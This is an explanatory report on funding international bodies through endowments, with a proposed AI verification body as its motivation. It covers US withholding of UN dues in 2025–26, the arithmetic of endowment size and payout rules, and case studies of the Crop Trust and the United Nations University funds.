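# Endowment financing for international public bodies

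## How invested capital can pay for an international body

Endowment financing means paying an organisation's costs from the returns on capital that the organisation invests and keeps. Universities, museums and charitable foundations have long worked this way, but nearly all international bodies depend on yearly payments from governments. A government that pays a large share can slow or stop its payments if it dislikes what the body does. This problem would be acute for an AI verification body, a proposed international organisation that would check whether states and companies keep an agreement on advanced AI, because the states with the most to inspect would probably also be the largest contributors.

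### Assessed and voluntary contributions

Governments fund international bodies through assessed contributions, which member states owe under an agreed scale, and voluntary contributions, which governments or private donors choose to make, often for a named purpose. *United Nations Issues* (2025), a US Congressional Research Service briefing, explains that the United Nations relies on both. Assessed contributions fund the regular budget, which covers the General Assembly, the Security Council and the Secretariat, while the children's fund UNICEF and the World Food Programme depend mainly on voluntary contributions. Every three years the General Assembly sets the scale for the regular budget according to each country's capacity to pay. The United States currently owes 22% of the budget, China 20% and Japan 6.9%, so three of the 193 members owe almost half.

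A donor can end a voluntary contribution without breaking any rule. In July 2025 the US Congress cancelled $436.9 million that it had already approved for the year, which emptied the account that had funded most US core voluntary contributions to UN funds and programmes.

A state accepts a legal duty to pay assessed dues when it joins an international body, but no court or tax collector enforces that duty. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a member can lose its vote in the General Assembly once its arrears reach two years' worth of contributions. This penalty is slow to take effect, and it does not affect a member's seat or veto on the Security Council.

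This leaves room for budget withholding, in which a state refuses or delays payment to influence a body's conduct. Most of a secretariat's costs are salaries and contracts agreed before the year begins, so losing a fifth of its income disrupts its work within months. The withholding state keeps the money and loses nothing at first. A state assessed at a tenth of one per cent is equally free to withhold but has almost no leverage, because the body can manage without its payment. States can withhold again every year, so a body that gives way to obtain this year's dues has no assurance of receiving next year's.

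Late payment alone does not prove pressure, because the definition includes motive. Some American arrears arise because the US and UN financial years differ. Others date from the 1980s, when President Reagan withheld money and the State Department began deferring payment of certain dues, so part of the American contribution still arrives a year late. China has also at times paid late enough to worsen the UN's cash shortages.

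### The American withholding of 2025 and 2026

The second Trump administration has been open about its motive. ABC News' *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes* (2026), an Associated Press report, states that the administration paid the United Nations nothing in 2025, which can be true only of the regular budget because the Congressional Research Service counts a transfer of about $680 million for peacekeeping that October. On 28 January 2026 António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wrote to all member states that the UN had survived unpaid dues before but that this crisis was "categorically different". He gave the reason that decisions not to pay had now been formally announced, according to Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper that obtained the letter.

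In February the United States paid the UN $160 million. Its ambessador to the UN, Mike Waltz, promised more, "but there'll be more reforms with it" (Bloomberg Government, *Waltz Says UN Needs ‘Tough Love’ and Reforms*, 2026). In an opening statement for a House hearing in March, Waltz was asked how he meant to use the "leverage" that the subcommittee had given him (Office of Rep. Mario Díaz-Balart, 2026). The conditions became specific in April. BusinessWorld's *US wants curbs on China as a condition for paying UN dues* (2026) describes two diplomatic notes with nine demands, including an overhaul of the UN pension system, an end to long-distance business-class travel for mid-level staff and a 10% reduction in long-standing peacekeeping missions. The notes also sought action against Chinese influence at the UN, a demand largely unrelated to saving money.

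By 30 April the United States owed $2.037 billion to the UN's regular budget, or 73% of members' unpaid contributions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). The debt equalled nearly three-fifths of that year's regular budget. On 1 July the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said that cash for that budget would run out by the end of August unless more came in.

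The United States paid the UN $725 million in mid-September, a week before the General Assembly convened. This was slightly less than a year's dues, which are 22% of a $3.45 billion budget. The payment secured the American vote and left $1.312 billion owing, according to Arab News' *US pays $725 million to UN, easing its debt dispute* (2026). A month earlier, a US official had said that any payment would depend on continued reform. The United States also keeps back about $153.4 million in what it calls "policy-based withholdings". KSL's *US plans $725 million payment towards its large UN debt*, a Reuters report, lists $10.6 million of this as money meant for the Human Rights Council, which the administration accuses of bias against Israel. In October an Indian delegate told the Assembly's budget committee that one member, which he did not name, still owed more than 90% of the $1.46 billion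 outstanding, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026).

It is harder to establish how much all this has changed the UN. According to IISD's *UN's USD 3.45 Billion Budget for 2026 Reflects Deep Cuts*, the regular budget for 2026 is $270 million below that of 2025, with almost 19% fewer posts. The US government wanted a smaller UN, but Guterres had begun his own reform programme in March 2025, and a lack of cash would have forced cuts whatever the US asked for. Some US demands have not been met. Congress required written agreements giving US auditors timely access to the financial data of bodies it funds, and in June 2026 the State Department reported that no UN entity had entered into one.

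An older episode is better evidence that withholding can work. In the late 1990s, the United States was again deep in arrears and close to losing its vote when Congress passed the Helms-Biden agreement, which tied repayment to reforms. The Congressional Research Service notes that one result was a lower American share of the regular budget.

### Reserves, pre-funded budgets and endowments

International bodies usually guard against late payment with a cash reserve, which they draw on when dues are late and refill when the dues arrive. The UN has one, the Working Capital Fund, but for 75 years it could not build a larger reserve from unspent money. A rule required it to return that money to member states, including those in arrears, at the end of each budget period as credits against their future dues.

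The UN's old budget rule could require it to credit members with money it had never received. If the General Assembly approved spending of 100 but members paid only 80, the secretariat could spend only 80. The missing 20 could then count as unspent and be deducted from members' bills the next year. On 30 June 2026 the Assembly suspended this practice for a four-year trial, during which the UN will return unspent funds only if it holds the cash. Without the change, the UN would have had to give up $420 million from its regular budget in January 2027, according to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026). Ramanathan compared the decision to getting a damaged boat to the coast for repair.

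Even a healthy reserve would last only months. If a large contributor refuses to pay for a year or two, the reserve runs out and no late dues arrive to refill it.

A pre-funded budget is a fixed sum that a body raises in advance and spends down over a set number of years. With returns of 4% a year after inflation, about $811 million will cover spending of $100 million a year for ten years. No government can interrupt that spending by refusing to pay. However, the body needs new money in the eleventh year, and everyone knows this from the start.

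An endowment is capital that a body invests and keeps. The body spends only part of the returns each year and leaves the rest in the fund to offset inflation. The capital is called the corpus. A spending rule limits how much the body may withdraw each year, usually to a percentage of the fund's average value over several years. A fund manager, which may be a firm or a public office, invests the capital under a mandate that the body sets. A custodian, usually a bank, holds the securities, and the state where the custodian is located can freeze them.

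### How much capital a permanent budget needs

The calculation depends on the real return, which is the investment return after inflation. A fund that earns 6% while prices rise by 2% has a real return of a little under 4%. Using real returns keeps every figure in today's money.

Let E be the endowment, S the yearly spending and r the real return. Over a year the fund earns rE. If the body spends exactly that amount at the end of the year, the corpus starts the next year at its old value, and the process can repeat without end. So S = rE, which gives

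E = S/r

A body that spends $100 million a year needs an endowment of $2.5 billion if the real return is 4%, and $3.33 billion, a third more, if it is 3%. Nobody knows the future return when the fund is set up. Fees also increase the amount needed, to $2.86 billion if managers and custodians take half a percentage point out of the 4%.

If an endowment spends 4% of its capital a year, governments must provide 25 years' contributions at the outset. For a body with an annual budget of $100 million, a state with a 22% share would pay $550 million once instead of $22 million every year. Endowing the whole UN regular budget at the same rate would take about $86 billion. Endowments therefore suit small bodies far better than large ones, although a large body could use one to cover part of its budget and fund the rest from yearly dues.

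The formula assumes that costs rise no faster than prices in general, but they often rise faster. Specialist salaries tend to follow wages across the economy, which tend to outpace prices. A body's workload may also grow, as an AI verification body's might if the number of sites to inspect kept increasing.

If costs grow by g a year above inflation, the corpus has to grow at the same rate. Out of its yearly return rE the fund must pay S and also keep back gE. That gives rE = S + gE, or

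E = S/(r − g)

If a body spends $100 million in its first year, its costs grow by 1% a year and its investments return 4%, it needs an endowment of $3.33 billion. The fund earns $133 million in the first year, pays out $100 million and keeps $33 million, so it grows by the 1% needed to match rising costs. The body would need $5 billion if costs grew by 2% a year, and $10 billion if they grew by 3%.

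When g is equal to or greater than r, no finite sum is enough, because the founders must set aside money today for every future year. If costs grow more slowly than the fund, each later year needs a smaller sum today, and the total converges. If costs grow at 4% and the fund also earns 4%, every future year needs the same $96 million today, so the total grows without limit. A body in that position can still have a long-lived fund, but not a permanent one unless it holds its spending down or finds other income.

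### How long an insufficient fund lasts

Founders may fall short of the target, and a body may choose to spend at the full rate anyway. Suppose again that it pays its costs at the end of each year. After one year the fund holds E(1 + r) − S. After n years the original capital has grown to E(1 + r)^n, while the withdrawals, together with the returns that they would have earned, come to S[(1 + r)^n − 1]/r. The money runs out when the two amounts are equal. Solving for n gives

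n = −ln(1 − rE/S)/ln(1 + r)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The term rE/S is the share of yearly spending that the initial return covers. With $1 billion, costs of $100 million and a real return of 4%, that share is 40% and the fund lasts about 13 years. If its returns had only kept pace with inflation, it would have lasted ten.

| Starting capital | Time until the fund is empty, at $100 million a year and a 4% real return |
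|---|---|
| $0.5 billion | just under 6 years |
| $1 billion | 13 years |
| $1.5 billion | 23 years |
| $2 billion | 41 years |
| $2.4 billion | 82 years |
| $2.5 billion | never |

How long the fund lasts grows faster than its capital, and doubling the capital from $1 billion to $2 billion roughly triples the fund's life. A campaign that raises 80% of its target can pay for four decades of full spending or $80 million a year indefinitely.

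The same arithmetic makes mistaken assumptions slow to show. A $2.5 billion fund whose founders counted on a 4% return and constant costs would run out after about 47 years if the return turned out to be 3%. It would last about as long if the return were 4% but costs grew by 1% a year. In either case the early accounts would look healthy, and the people who chose the assumptions would have retired long before the money ran out.

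### Spending rules and market falls

Markets do not return a steady 4% a year, so a body that spent 4% of its fund's value on a single day each year would have to dismiss staff after every crash and rehire them after every boom. A standard payout rule reduces these swings by letting the body spend, each year, 4% of the fund's average value over the last twelve quarters. The United Nations University, the International Monetary Fund and the Crop Trust, which supports seed collections, all hold endowments with their own payout rules.

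Suppose a fund has stood at $2.5 billion for three years, so the permitted payout is $100 million. Markets then fall, and the fund loses 30% of its value and stays there. One year later, the average covers eight quarters at the old value and four at 70% of it. The average is then 90% of the old value, so the payout falls by 10%, to $90 million. After two years it is $80 million. After three years, all twelve quarters reflect the fall, and the payout is down by the full 30%, to $70 million.

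Under this rule, the body still bears the loss, but managers have three years to let contracts expire and leave posts vacant. If markets recover fully after a year, at most four low quarters enter the average, and the payout never drops by more than 10%.

Smoothing further reduces the corpus after a fall in its value. One year after the fall, the $90 million draw is 5.1% of a fund now worth $1.75 billion, well above the intended 4%. Over the three years of adjustment, the body draws about $41 million more than it would have at 4% of current value, and it does so when the fund is weakest.

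### Why early losses do lasting damage

If nobody withdraws money from a fund, the order of good and bad years does not affect its final value. A decade at 0% followed by a decade at 8% leaves the same sum as the reverse, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. The order matters once the body makes withdrawals, because each dollar it spends also costs it whatever that dollar would have earned afterwards. If the good years come late, the money spent early earns none of their returns.

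If the $2.5 billion fund spends a fixed $100 million a year and earns 8% a year in one decade and 0% in the other, its value after twenty years depends on which decade comes first. It holds about $2.95 billion if the 8% decade comes first and about $1.79 billion if the 0% decade does, a difference of more than $1.1 billion. Total spending and the average return, about 3.9% a year, are the same in both cases. At a 4% spending rate, the larger fund could then support $118 million a year and the smaller one $72 million.

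A sudden fall does similar harm. If the new fund loses 30% at the start and the body keeps spending $100 million a year, the remaining $1.75 billion lasts about 31 years, even with steady 4% returns from then on. A new fund has no gains from earlier years to absorb such a loss, and it may not yet have received all the capital its founders promised.

A strict percentage rule protects the corpus from this effect but shifts the loss to the budget. If the body withdraws 4% of the fund's current value each year, the fund ends the twenty years at about $2.39 billion whichever decade comes first. But if the poor decade comes first, the annual payout falls to $69 million by the tenth year. The body must then cut its work by almost a third or ask governments to make up the difference, and the governments best able to do so are the large contributors whose influence the endowment was supposed to limit.

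## The Crop Trust's endowment for seed collections

The Global Crop Diversity Trust (Crop Trust) raises capital mainly from governments and spends part of the returns on genebanks, which store seeds and other living plant material for breeders, researchers and farmers. At the end of 2025 its endowment held $398 million, and it paid out $10 million that year. The Crop Trust, based in Bonn, has about 56 staff and is much smaller than a UN agency, but it has run an endowment for two decades, through the crash of 2008, the market losses of 2022 and the aid cuts of 2025.

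### Why seed collections need permanent funding

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and a group of research centres now called CGIAR promoted the idea of a permanent fund for seed collections. In October 2004 seven states signed the agreement that set up the Crop Trust as an independent organisation under international law. Twenty-eight countries have signed it, according to the Crop Trust's audited accounts for 2025. The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, or Plant Treaty, commits its members to conserve crop varieties and to share samples of many of them. In 2006 its Governing Body recognised the Crop Trust as an essential part of the treaty's funding strategy.

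Seeds slowly die even in cold storage, so a genebank has to test its samples, plant the weakening ones to harvest fresh seed, and check the harvest for disease. It also has to keep duplicates at another site and send seed to people who ask for it. If this work is interrupted, a variety that exists nowhere else can be lost, and later funding cannot bring it back. Research grants are poorly suited to this work because they usually last a few years and applicants have to propose something new, while a genebank's job is to preserve what it already has.

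The costs are also regular enough to estimate. In 2014 the Crop Trust estimated that keeping one sample in an international collection forever would cost $625, which would yield $25 a year if invested at a 4% real return. CGIAR's genebanks hold about 823,000 samples, so at that price their collections would need roughly $514 million. Both figures appear in an external review by the consultancy SRI Executive, which the Crop Trust (2025) published with its own responses.

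This is a strong argument for steady funding, which could come from an endowment or from reliable yearly dues paid by governments. In practice, governments had not provided this stability, and genebanks told the reviewers that they would struggle to find similar support elsewhere.

### What the endowment pays for

Most grants from the Crop Trust's endowment go to working genebanks rather than to the Trust's best-known symbol, the Svalbard Global Seed Vault. Genebanks store duplicates of their seeds in the vault, which is inside an Arctic mountain. In 2024 the Crop Trust spent 67% of its withdrawal from the endowment on genebank grants, 13% on services that many genebanks share, such as a common database and quality standards, and 20% on its own operations.

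The Crop Trust made its first long-term grant in 2006, giving the International Rice Research Institute in the Philippines $100,000 a year. Its latest agreement with the institute, which it extended for five years in 2023, guarantees $1.4 million a year. Genebanks that meet agreed standards can obtain a partnership agreement like this one, which covers most of their essential work. Others receive smaller grants for particular crops. In November 2024, three centres had partnership agreements and nine had the smaller grants.

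The Crop Trust set the payments under its partnership agreements to cover 80–90% of essential costs, based on estimates from a 2018 study. Costs have risen since, and genebanks complained to the reviewers about the widening gap between payments and costs. The reviewers also found that one genebank had qualified for an agreement but could not get one because the endowment was too small.

Norway owns the vault, according to the Crop Trust's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*. The vault's *10 year technical and financial report 2007* (2017) calls the Norwegian agriculture ministry its "main funder and liable authority". The ministry rents the building from the state property agency, and the Nordic Genetic Resource Centre (NordGen) manages the seeds. The Crop Trust helps pay the running costs from its endowment and uses project money to help poorer genebanks multiply their seeds and ship them to Svalbard.

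The endowment's contribution to the vault's costs must be modest. In 2025 the Crop Trust took $7.8 million from the endowment for all its programmes, and that money also supported thirteen genebanks and the shared services. Norway has spent far more on the building, including €20 million in 2019 for a watertight tunnel and better cooling. That is more than the endowment paid out for all purposes in 2024 and 2025 together.

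NordGen's *Annual Progress Report 2025* says the current agreement between Norway, NordGen and the Crop Trust dates from July 2017 and has a term of ten years, so they will need a new one by mid-2027.

The Svalbard vault's most important test so far came when the International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas, whose genebank the endowment also supports, had to abandon its headquarters near Aleppo during the Syrian war. Between 2015 and 2019, the center took back about 116,000 samples from the vault and used them to rebuild its collection in Morocco and Lebanon. It has since resumed sending duplicates to Svalbard. The backup worked because Norway kept the duplicates safe and the genebank had somewhere to plant them, both of which required money.

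### Targets and money raised

The Crop Trust has repeatedly missed its targets for the endowment. In 2012 it aimed to pay for all of CGIAR's genebanks from the endowment by 2017. Its strategic plan for 2014–2024 then set a target of $850 million by 2018. The endowment stood at $273 million at the end of 2018, which probably included a loan from Germany.

The Crop Trust now aims for an endowment of $625 million by 2030, enough to provide $25 million a year at a 4% payout. It still wants to reach $850 million eventually but no longer gives a date.

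| End of year | Value of the endowment, in millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 31.8 |
| 2007 | 82.7 |
| 2008 | 82.5 |
| 2010 | 120 |
| 2013 | 169.5 |
| 2015 | 157.3 |
| 2018 | 273 |
| 2020 | 365.5 |
| 2021 | 339 |
| 2022 | 277 |
| 2023 | 305 |
| 2024 | 357 |
| 2025 | 398 |

The figures for 2018 and 2020 are probably not comparable with the later ones. The reported value fell in 2021 even though shares did well that year, and the size of the drop suggests that the Crop Trust stopped counting the German loan, then worth about $60 million, as part of the endowment. Without the loan, the fund would have reached only about a quarter of the $850 million target in 2018.

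To reach $625 million by the end of 2030, the fund must grow by $227 million in five years. If it earns 7% a year before inflation and pays out 3.5%, the returns it keeps will supply about a third of that increase. Donors would have to provide the rest, about $28 million a year. They gave $137 million in the ten years to 2024, which is about half as much per year.

SRI Executive's review called the 2030 target "challenging" in one place and unlikely to be met in another. The second description fits the arithmetic better. Five of the seven board members who answered the review's survey (71%) thought even $850 million was achievable, but only 52% of staff agreed. Some staff worried that unrealistic goals made failure look inevitable.

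### Who gave the capital

By 30 June 2026, the Crop Trust had received $296.8 million in contributions, excluding investment gains on the loan (Crop Trust, 2026).

| Donor | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 83.2 | 28% |
| United States | 81.5 | 27% |
| Norway | 33.8 | 11% |
| United Kingdom | 28.3 | 10% |
| Australia | 20.2 | 7% |
| Sweden | 11.9 | 4% |
| Switzerland | 11.0 | 4% |
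| Gates Foundation and UN Foundation | 8.0 | 3% |
| New Zealand | 6.6 | 2% |
| All others | 12.5 | 4% |

Governments have given 96% of the endowment's money, and Germany and the United States together have given more than half. Funding is more concentrated than in the UN's regular budget, where the top two contributors owe 42%. China and Japan, both large UN contributors, have given the endowment nothing. India has given about $560,000, and Egypt and Ethiopia have given $25,000 each.

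Seed and agrochemical companies and their trade associations have given about $3.5 million, just over 1% of the total. Companies that breed crops benefit from the collections, but so do their competitors, and all of them can obtain much of the material without paying for its upkeep. The same is true of governments, which may explain why so few have made large contributions.

Donations also vary greatly from year to year. In 2024 the endowment received a record $37.7 million, according to the Crop Trust's annual summary. The governments of Germany, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States gave nearly all of it, and one contribution of $21 million through KfW, Germany's state development bank, made up more than half. In 2025 the endowment received $57,000. The total hardly changed in the first half of 2026.

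In 2022 the Crop Trust's board approved $3 million from reserves for a three-year fundraising campaign, and in 2025 it raised the budget to $4.5 million and extended the campaign to 2028. The reviewers found that the original proposal had no detailed costed plan and no measures of success, so nobody could tell how much the campaign had contributed to the record year. In 2025 the Crop Trust spent $735,000 of reserves on the campaign, thirteen times what donors added to the endowment. Large gifts can take years to arrange, so a single year is too short a test, but without agreed measures the board cannot know when to end the campaign.

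### Spending and investment rules

The Crop Trust aims for a real return of at least 4% a year after fees, measured over ten years. Its spending rule caps annual withdrawals at 4% of the endowment's average value over twelve quarters. The board approves a lower limit for each year, and the Crop Trust has usually spent less than that limit. In 2024 the board allowed 3.5% and the Crop Trust withdrew 3.06%, or $9.2 million. In 2025 it allowed 3.7% and the Crop Trust withdrew 3.31%, or $10.0 million.

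When the fund is growing, its average value lags behind its current value. The 2025 withdrawal implies an average of about $303 million, although the fund began the year at $357 million. The withdrawal was only 2.8% of that opening value. Drawing the full 4% of the average would have given genebanks another $2 million but left less capital to grow.

The Crop Trust's spending rule does not guarantee that donors' original contributions will remain unspent, although the Trust says it spends only investment income. The rule limits spending according to the fund's average value, so the board can approve a payout after a year of losses. If losses continued for long enough, withdrawals would eventually draw on those contributions. At the end of 2025, the endowment held about $100 million more than donors had contributed, which provides some buffer, though a smaller one after inflation.

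On that date, the main dollar fund held 52% in shares, 26% in private markets, 15% in bonds, 6% in hedge funds and 1% in cash. Private-market investments do not trade on public exchanges, so they can be slow to sell, and they are hard to value. The Crop Trust generally accepts the values that the underlying private funds report, and about 30% of the dollar fund depends on estimates that outsiders cannot check against market prices. These estimates are included in the twelve-quarter average, so they affect how much the Crop Trust may spend.

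The Crop Trust wants to be able to turn 75% of the endowment into cash within three months in normal markets, and it met this target at the end of 2025. It has little room for more private holdings, which made up 23% of the dollar fund and the euro loan fund combined. Repaying the loan removes mainly bonds, which raises that share. A payout of 3% or 4% is small enough that the body would probably not have to sell private stakes in a hurry, but most of its saleable assets could fall in price at once.

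Investment fees on the dollar fund came to $1.85 million in 2025, about half a per cent of its value. The Crop Trust paid investment firms 18 cents for every dollar it withdrew for its work. Mercer, which manages the endowment, charges 0.13% a year, and most of the remaining fees go to the managers it hires. SRI Executive compared Mercer's rate with the 0.21–0.30% paid by other non-profit clients, but those clients had $51–100 million to invest, and larger funds can normally negotiate lower rates.

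The board has also committed the portfolio to net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2040. An internal assessment in 2023 concluded that the commitment had not materially reduced returns.

### Returns after inflation

The endowment earned 7.3% in 2024 and 14.3% in 2025. The 2025 result was about twice the benchmark of US inflation plus 4%, which came to 7.1%.

Before these good years, the endowment's value fell from $339 million to $277 million in 2022. The Crop Trust withdrew about $11 million and received at least $6 million in donations, so its investments must have lost at least $57 million, or a sixth of the fund. That year's withdrawal was still the largest of the decade to 2024, because the twelve-quarter average delayed the effect of the loss on genebanks.

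The fund ended 2008 almost exactly where it began, at $82.5 million. The effect of that year's crash is harder to see because the fund was young and still raising capital, and new donations can offset investment losses in the total.

The endowment aims to return 4% a year above inflation, but it returned about 1% above inflation from 2016 to 2024. SRI Executive's figures give an average return of 4.38% a year before inflation for that period, when US consumer prices rose by a little over 3% a year. These figures do not support SRI Executive's judgement that the endowment was broadly in line with its aim. Including the strong result of 2025 raises the ten-year average real return to about 2%, half the target.

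The review also reports that US inflation plus 4% averaged 1.07% a year between 2019 and 2024. Prices would have had to fall by about 3% a year for that to be right, but they rose sharply. The error makes the fund appear to have beaten its benchmark comfortably.

A fund that earns 2% in real terms and pays out 3% loses about 1% of its purchasing power every year. Between 2015 and 2024, donations helped to conceal this loss by keeping the balance rising. A founder who relied on the 4% assumption in 2016 would so far have been too optimistic. But ten years that include 2022 may be an unlucky sample, and a few more years like 2025 would change that conclusion.

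### The German loan

Donations to the Crop Trust fell sharply in 2014 and 2015, and it began to look for capital that governments would not have to give outright. Interest rates were very low, so it hoped to borrow money, invest it at a higher return and keep the difference.

In October 2017 KfW lent the Crop Trust €50 million for fifteen years at 1.39%, with no repayments due for the first five. Germany and the Netherlands granted €4.4 million towards the interest, which reduced the effective rate to 0.5%. The Crop Trust kept the loan in a separate euro fund, where it hoped to earn about 3% a year, and by 2025 it held 95% of that fund in bonds. Because the investments and the debt were both in euros, the Crop Trust avoided the risk that exchange-rate changes would leave it unable to repay.

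The plan was initially expected to earn about €1.25 million a year, or 2.5% of €50 million. This income would have shrunk as the Crop Trust repaid the loan, and it depended on bonds holding their value. If the euro fund had fallen short of the debt, the Crop Trust would have had to use the main endowment as a last resort.

By the end of 2025 the Crop Trust had repaid €17 million of the loan and still owed €33 million. The euro fund was then worth €38.6 million, according to the Crop Trust's summary of the year. In November the board had decided to repay the rest in 2026 instead of over the remaining seven years. By 30 June 2026 the Crop Trust's list of funding no longer included the loan, and the endowment had gained $5.47 million from it.

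Most of this gain was public subsidy. The surplus at the end of 2025 was about €5.3 million, but governments had put in €4.4 million to help pay the interest. Unless the euro fund paid out income before 2024, investing the loan earned less than €1 million over eight years, after interest and fees. At the end of 2024 the surplus was under €4 million, less than the subsidy. Germany and the Netherlands could have achieved almost as much by giving the €4.4 million directly to the endowment.

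With encouragement from its major donors, the Crop Trust had also spent several years exploring whether to borrow on a much larger scale, by issuing bonds and investing the proceeds. In its response to the review, management called this a mistake because the plan relied on unrealistic financial assumptions and led traditional donors to believe that they could leave the Crop Trust's future to the capital markets. Management did not mention the KfW loan, which, like the bonds, depended on earning more than the cost of borrowing.

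Borrowed capital has a further drawback for a body that wants a permanent income, because the body must eventually repay it. Only the accumulated gain stays in the endowment, and at 4% a gain of $5.47 million provides about $219,000 a year.

### Who controls the fund

The Executive Board approves the investment policy, sets each year's withdrawal and appoints the executive director. The Plant Treaty's Governing Body appoints four of its members, at least two of them from developing countries, and the Donors' Council appoints another four, at least one from a developing country. FAO and CGIAR each name a non-voting member, and the executive director is automatically a member. The constitution allows two further appointments to improve the board's expertise or balance.

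The treaty's members therefore fill as many seats as the donors do, although some governments belong to both groups. No seat is reserved for a particular donor, so a government that has given $80 million is not guaranteed one. The Plant Treaty's Governing Body also gives the Crop Trust overall policy guidance.

Apart from making these appointments, the Donors' Council only advises, and many of its members take little interest. The council has 37 eligible members, but a median of about 23 people attended its meetings between 2018 and 2024, and only half of the Crop Trust's leadership thought it played a meaningful role. The reviewers described some members as "dormant" and recommended involving them more. Inactive donors may help the Crop Trust stay independent, but they are a problem for its fundraising, because a government that has stopped attending is unlikely to be planning another large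 contribution.

An Investment Committee recommends the investment strategy and checks the results every quarter. It had six members at the time of the review, three of them outside experts, and they serve without pay. The Crop Trust formerly split the fund between two firms, Mercer and DWS, which made it harder to hold either responsible. After a tender in 2021, it gave Mercer the whole fund to manage, under an agreement signed in January 2022. Mercer now selects the fund managers and runs the portfolio within the board's policy.

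This arrangement gives the Crop Trust, a small organisation, expertise it could not afford to employ, but also makes it dependent on a single firm for its investments and much of its information about them. The Investment Committee reviews Mercer each year, starting from Mercer's own annual report, and records its conclusions only in its meeting minutes. SRI Executive found no sign that the Crop Trust had lost control, but recommended a written assessment with fixed criteria and comparisons with other firms. Management agreed to formalise the documentation.

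The reviewers described the Crop Trust as well governed, and board attendance exceeded 80% at every meeting from 2018 to 2024. However, it reached only the second level, "Developing", on SRI Executive's four-level scale. It had no internal auditor, no regular evaluation of the board and, apart from financial limits, no clear written division of authority between the board and management. The reviewers thought the Crop Trust could still manage without an internal auditor at its present size. They also wanted more investment knowledge on the board, because it has the final say over the endowment and few of its members are trained to manage one.

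The board commissioned this review, as the constitution requires, and 26 of the 42 people the reviewers interviewed belonged to the Crop Trust or its governing bodies. The reviewers also relied on the Crop Trust to introduce them to partners. The review's general praise therefore deserves less weight than the specific weaknesses it reports, which the organisation had no reason to invent.

### What happened when donors cut back

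In 2025 the US government dismantled USAID, its foreign aid agency, which had donated to the Crop Trust in 2024. Other governments also cut their aid budgets. The Crop Trust's total receipts from donors, including money for the endowment, fell from $61 million in 2024 to $7.2 million in 2025. Part of the fall was due to timing, because donors often pay for several years of project work at once, but new money for the endowment did nearly disappear.

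The endowment's annual payout still rose, from $9.2 million to $10.0 million. Spending on projects fell from $10.5 million to $8.9 million. The thirteen genebanks with long-term funding kept it. AfricaRice, which looks after Africa's largest rice collection, became eligible for a fuller partnership agreement. The Crop Trust also agreed to replace the World Agroforestry Centre genebank's temporary grants with long-term support from 2026.

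The United States could not take back the $81.5 million it had already given. If that money generated a proportionate share of the payout, it funded about $2.8 million of the Crop Trust's work in 2025, while the US government was closing its aid agency.

The Crop Trust's case is good evidence that an endowment can protect a body from a general cut in aid, but weaker evidence that it can protect one from a donor who withholds money to influence it. There is no indication that the United States was trying to change the Crop Trust's conduct, and a seed collection gives governments little reason to try. A major donor would have more reason to put pressure on an inspectorate that accused it of breaking an agreement.

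The endowment also protects only part of the Crop Trust's work, paying for 47% of its spending in 2025. Project grants paid for another 42%. Norway supplied 73% of the project money and Germany 23%. If Norway had stopped its grants, the Crop Trust would have lost nearly a third of its total budget and would have had to cut mostly its help to national genebanks. It gives these genebanks technical support through projects, and under its current plan it does not intend to offer them long-term funding before 2030.

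International genebanks are better protected, but their budgets still depend on other donors. The endowment provided 54% of the Crop Trust's genebank grants in 2024, up from 10% in 2015, but those grants are only part of the genebanks' income. In a bad year, a centre with one of the smaller grants could lose much of its other funding and have only enough left to maintain part of its collection. One international genebank told the reviewers that Crop Trust money had helped it sustain "minimal routine Genebank activities" when it had no other funding.

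From 2017 to 2021, a CGIAR programme called the Genebank Platform paid for services such as quality control and data systems across the network. When it closed, the Crop Trust began to pay for many of these services from the endowment. Genebanks welcomed the decision, but it left less money for grants to individual collections. The share of the Crop Trust's programme staff costs paid from the endowment also rose, from 10% in 2020 to 46% in 2024.

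Donors cannot threaten to withdraw past gifts to the endowment, but they can attach conditions to new ones. In 2024, KfW contributed $21 million to conserve neglected crops in national and regional genebanks in Africa, although the Crop Trust's 2023 plan had reserved long-term support for international genebanks until 2030. This purpose is compatible with the organisation's wider mandate, which includes national collections. However, the Crop Trust also has a strong reason to accept donors' conditions, because its endowment is $227 million short of its target.

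## Endowed and unendowed institutes at the United Nations University

The United Nations University has a single endowment fund and divides the income among its institutes according to how much capital each one's founders paid in. Some institutes rely mainly on this income, while others have no capital and depend on grants from their host countries. Because all of them answer to the same council and rector, comparing them gives better evidence of an endowment's effects than comparing unrelated organisations would.

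### A university without assessed contributions

The United Nations University is mainly a network of think tanks. Its 13 institutes in 12 countries study subjects such as water, public health and development economics. At the end of 2025 it had 678 personnel and only 366 postgraduate students, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

U Thant, then UN Secretary-General, proposed the university in 1969, and the General Assembly adopted its charter on 6 December 1973. The charter grants academic freedom, including the freedom to choose subjects, methods and researchers, and lets the university decide how to spend its money. It also requires voluntary contributions, or the income earned on them, to cover all the university's costs, and the university receives no money from the UN's regular budget.

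Under this arrangement, governments that saw no need for a UN university did not have to pay for one. But yearly donations alone would have left researchers dependent on governments whose policies they might criticise. An endowment offered them some income that no government could withdraw in response to their work.

Japan's pledge of $100 million for the endowment settled the choice of Tokyo for the headquarters. The UN and Japan signed a headquarters agreement in May 1976. Japan's education ministry still owns the building and pays for its repairs.

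### The fund and its spending rule

The UN Secretary-General has a fiduciary responsibility to invest the fund in the university's interest, and the UN pension fund's investment office helps him oversee it. The university's council decides how much to withdraw. In December 1999 it capped annual withdrawals at 5% of the fund's average market value over five years, a rate then used by American universities with endowments of similar size. The budgets for 2024–2025 and 2026–2027 use 4.5%, according to the university's *UNU Work Programme and Budget Estimates for the Biennium 2026-2027* (2025).

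The university budgets for two years at a time and plans to withdraw $35.9 million in 2026–2027, or about $18 million a year. At a withdrawal rate of 4.5% a year, this implies that the fund's value averaged about $399 million over five years. The Crop Trust's endowment is about the same size but paid out $10 million in 2025. The university's fund has to earn roughly 4.5% a year after inflation and fees to keep its purchasing power at this withdrawal rate.

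The university's five-year average spreads a loss over more years than the Crop Trust's three-year average. If the endowment permanently lost 30% of its value, the university's payout would drop by 6% of its original level each year for five years, instead of 10% a year for three. One year after the loss, the university would be withdrawing 6% of the remaining endowment.

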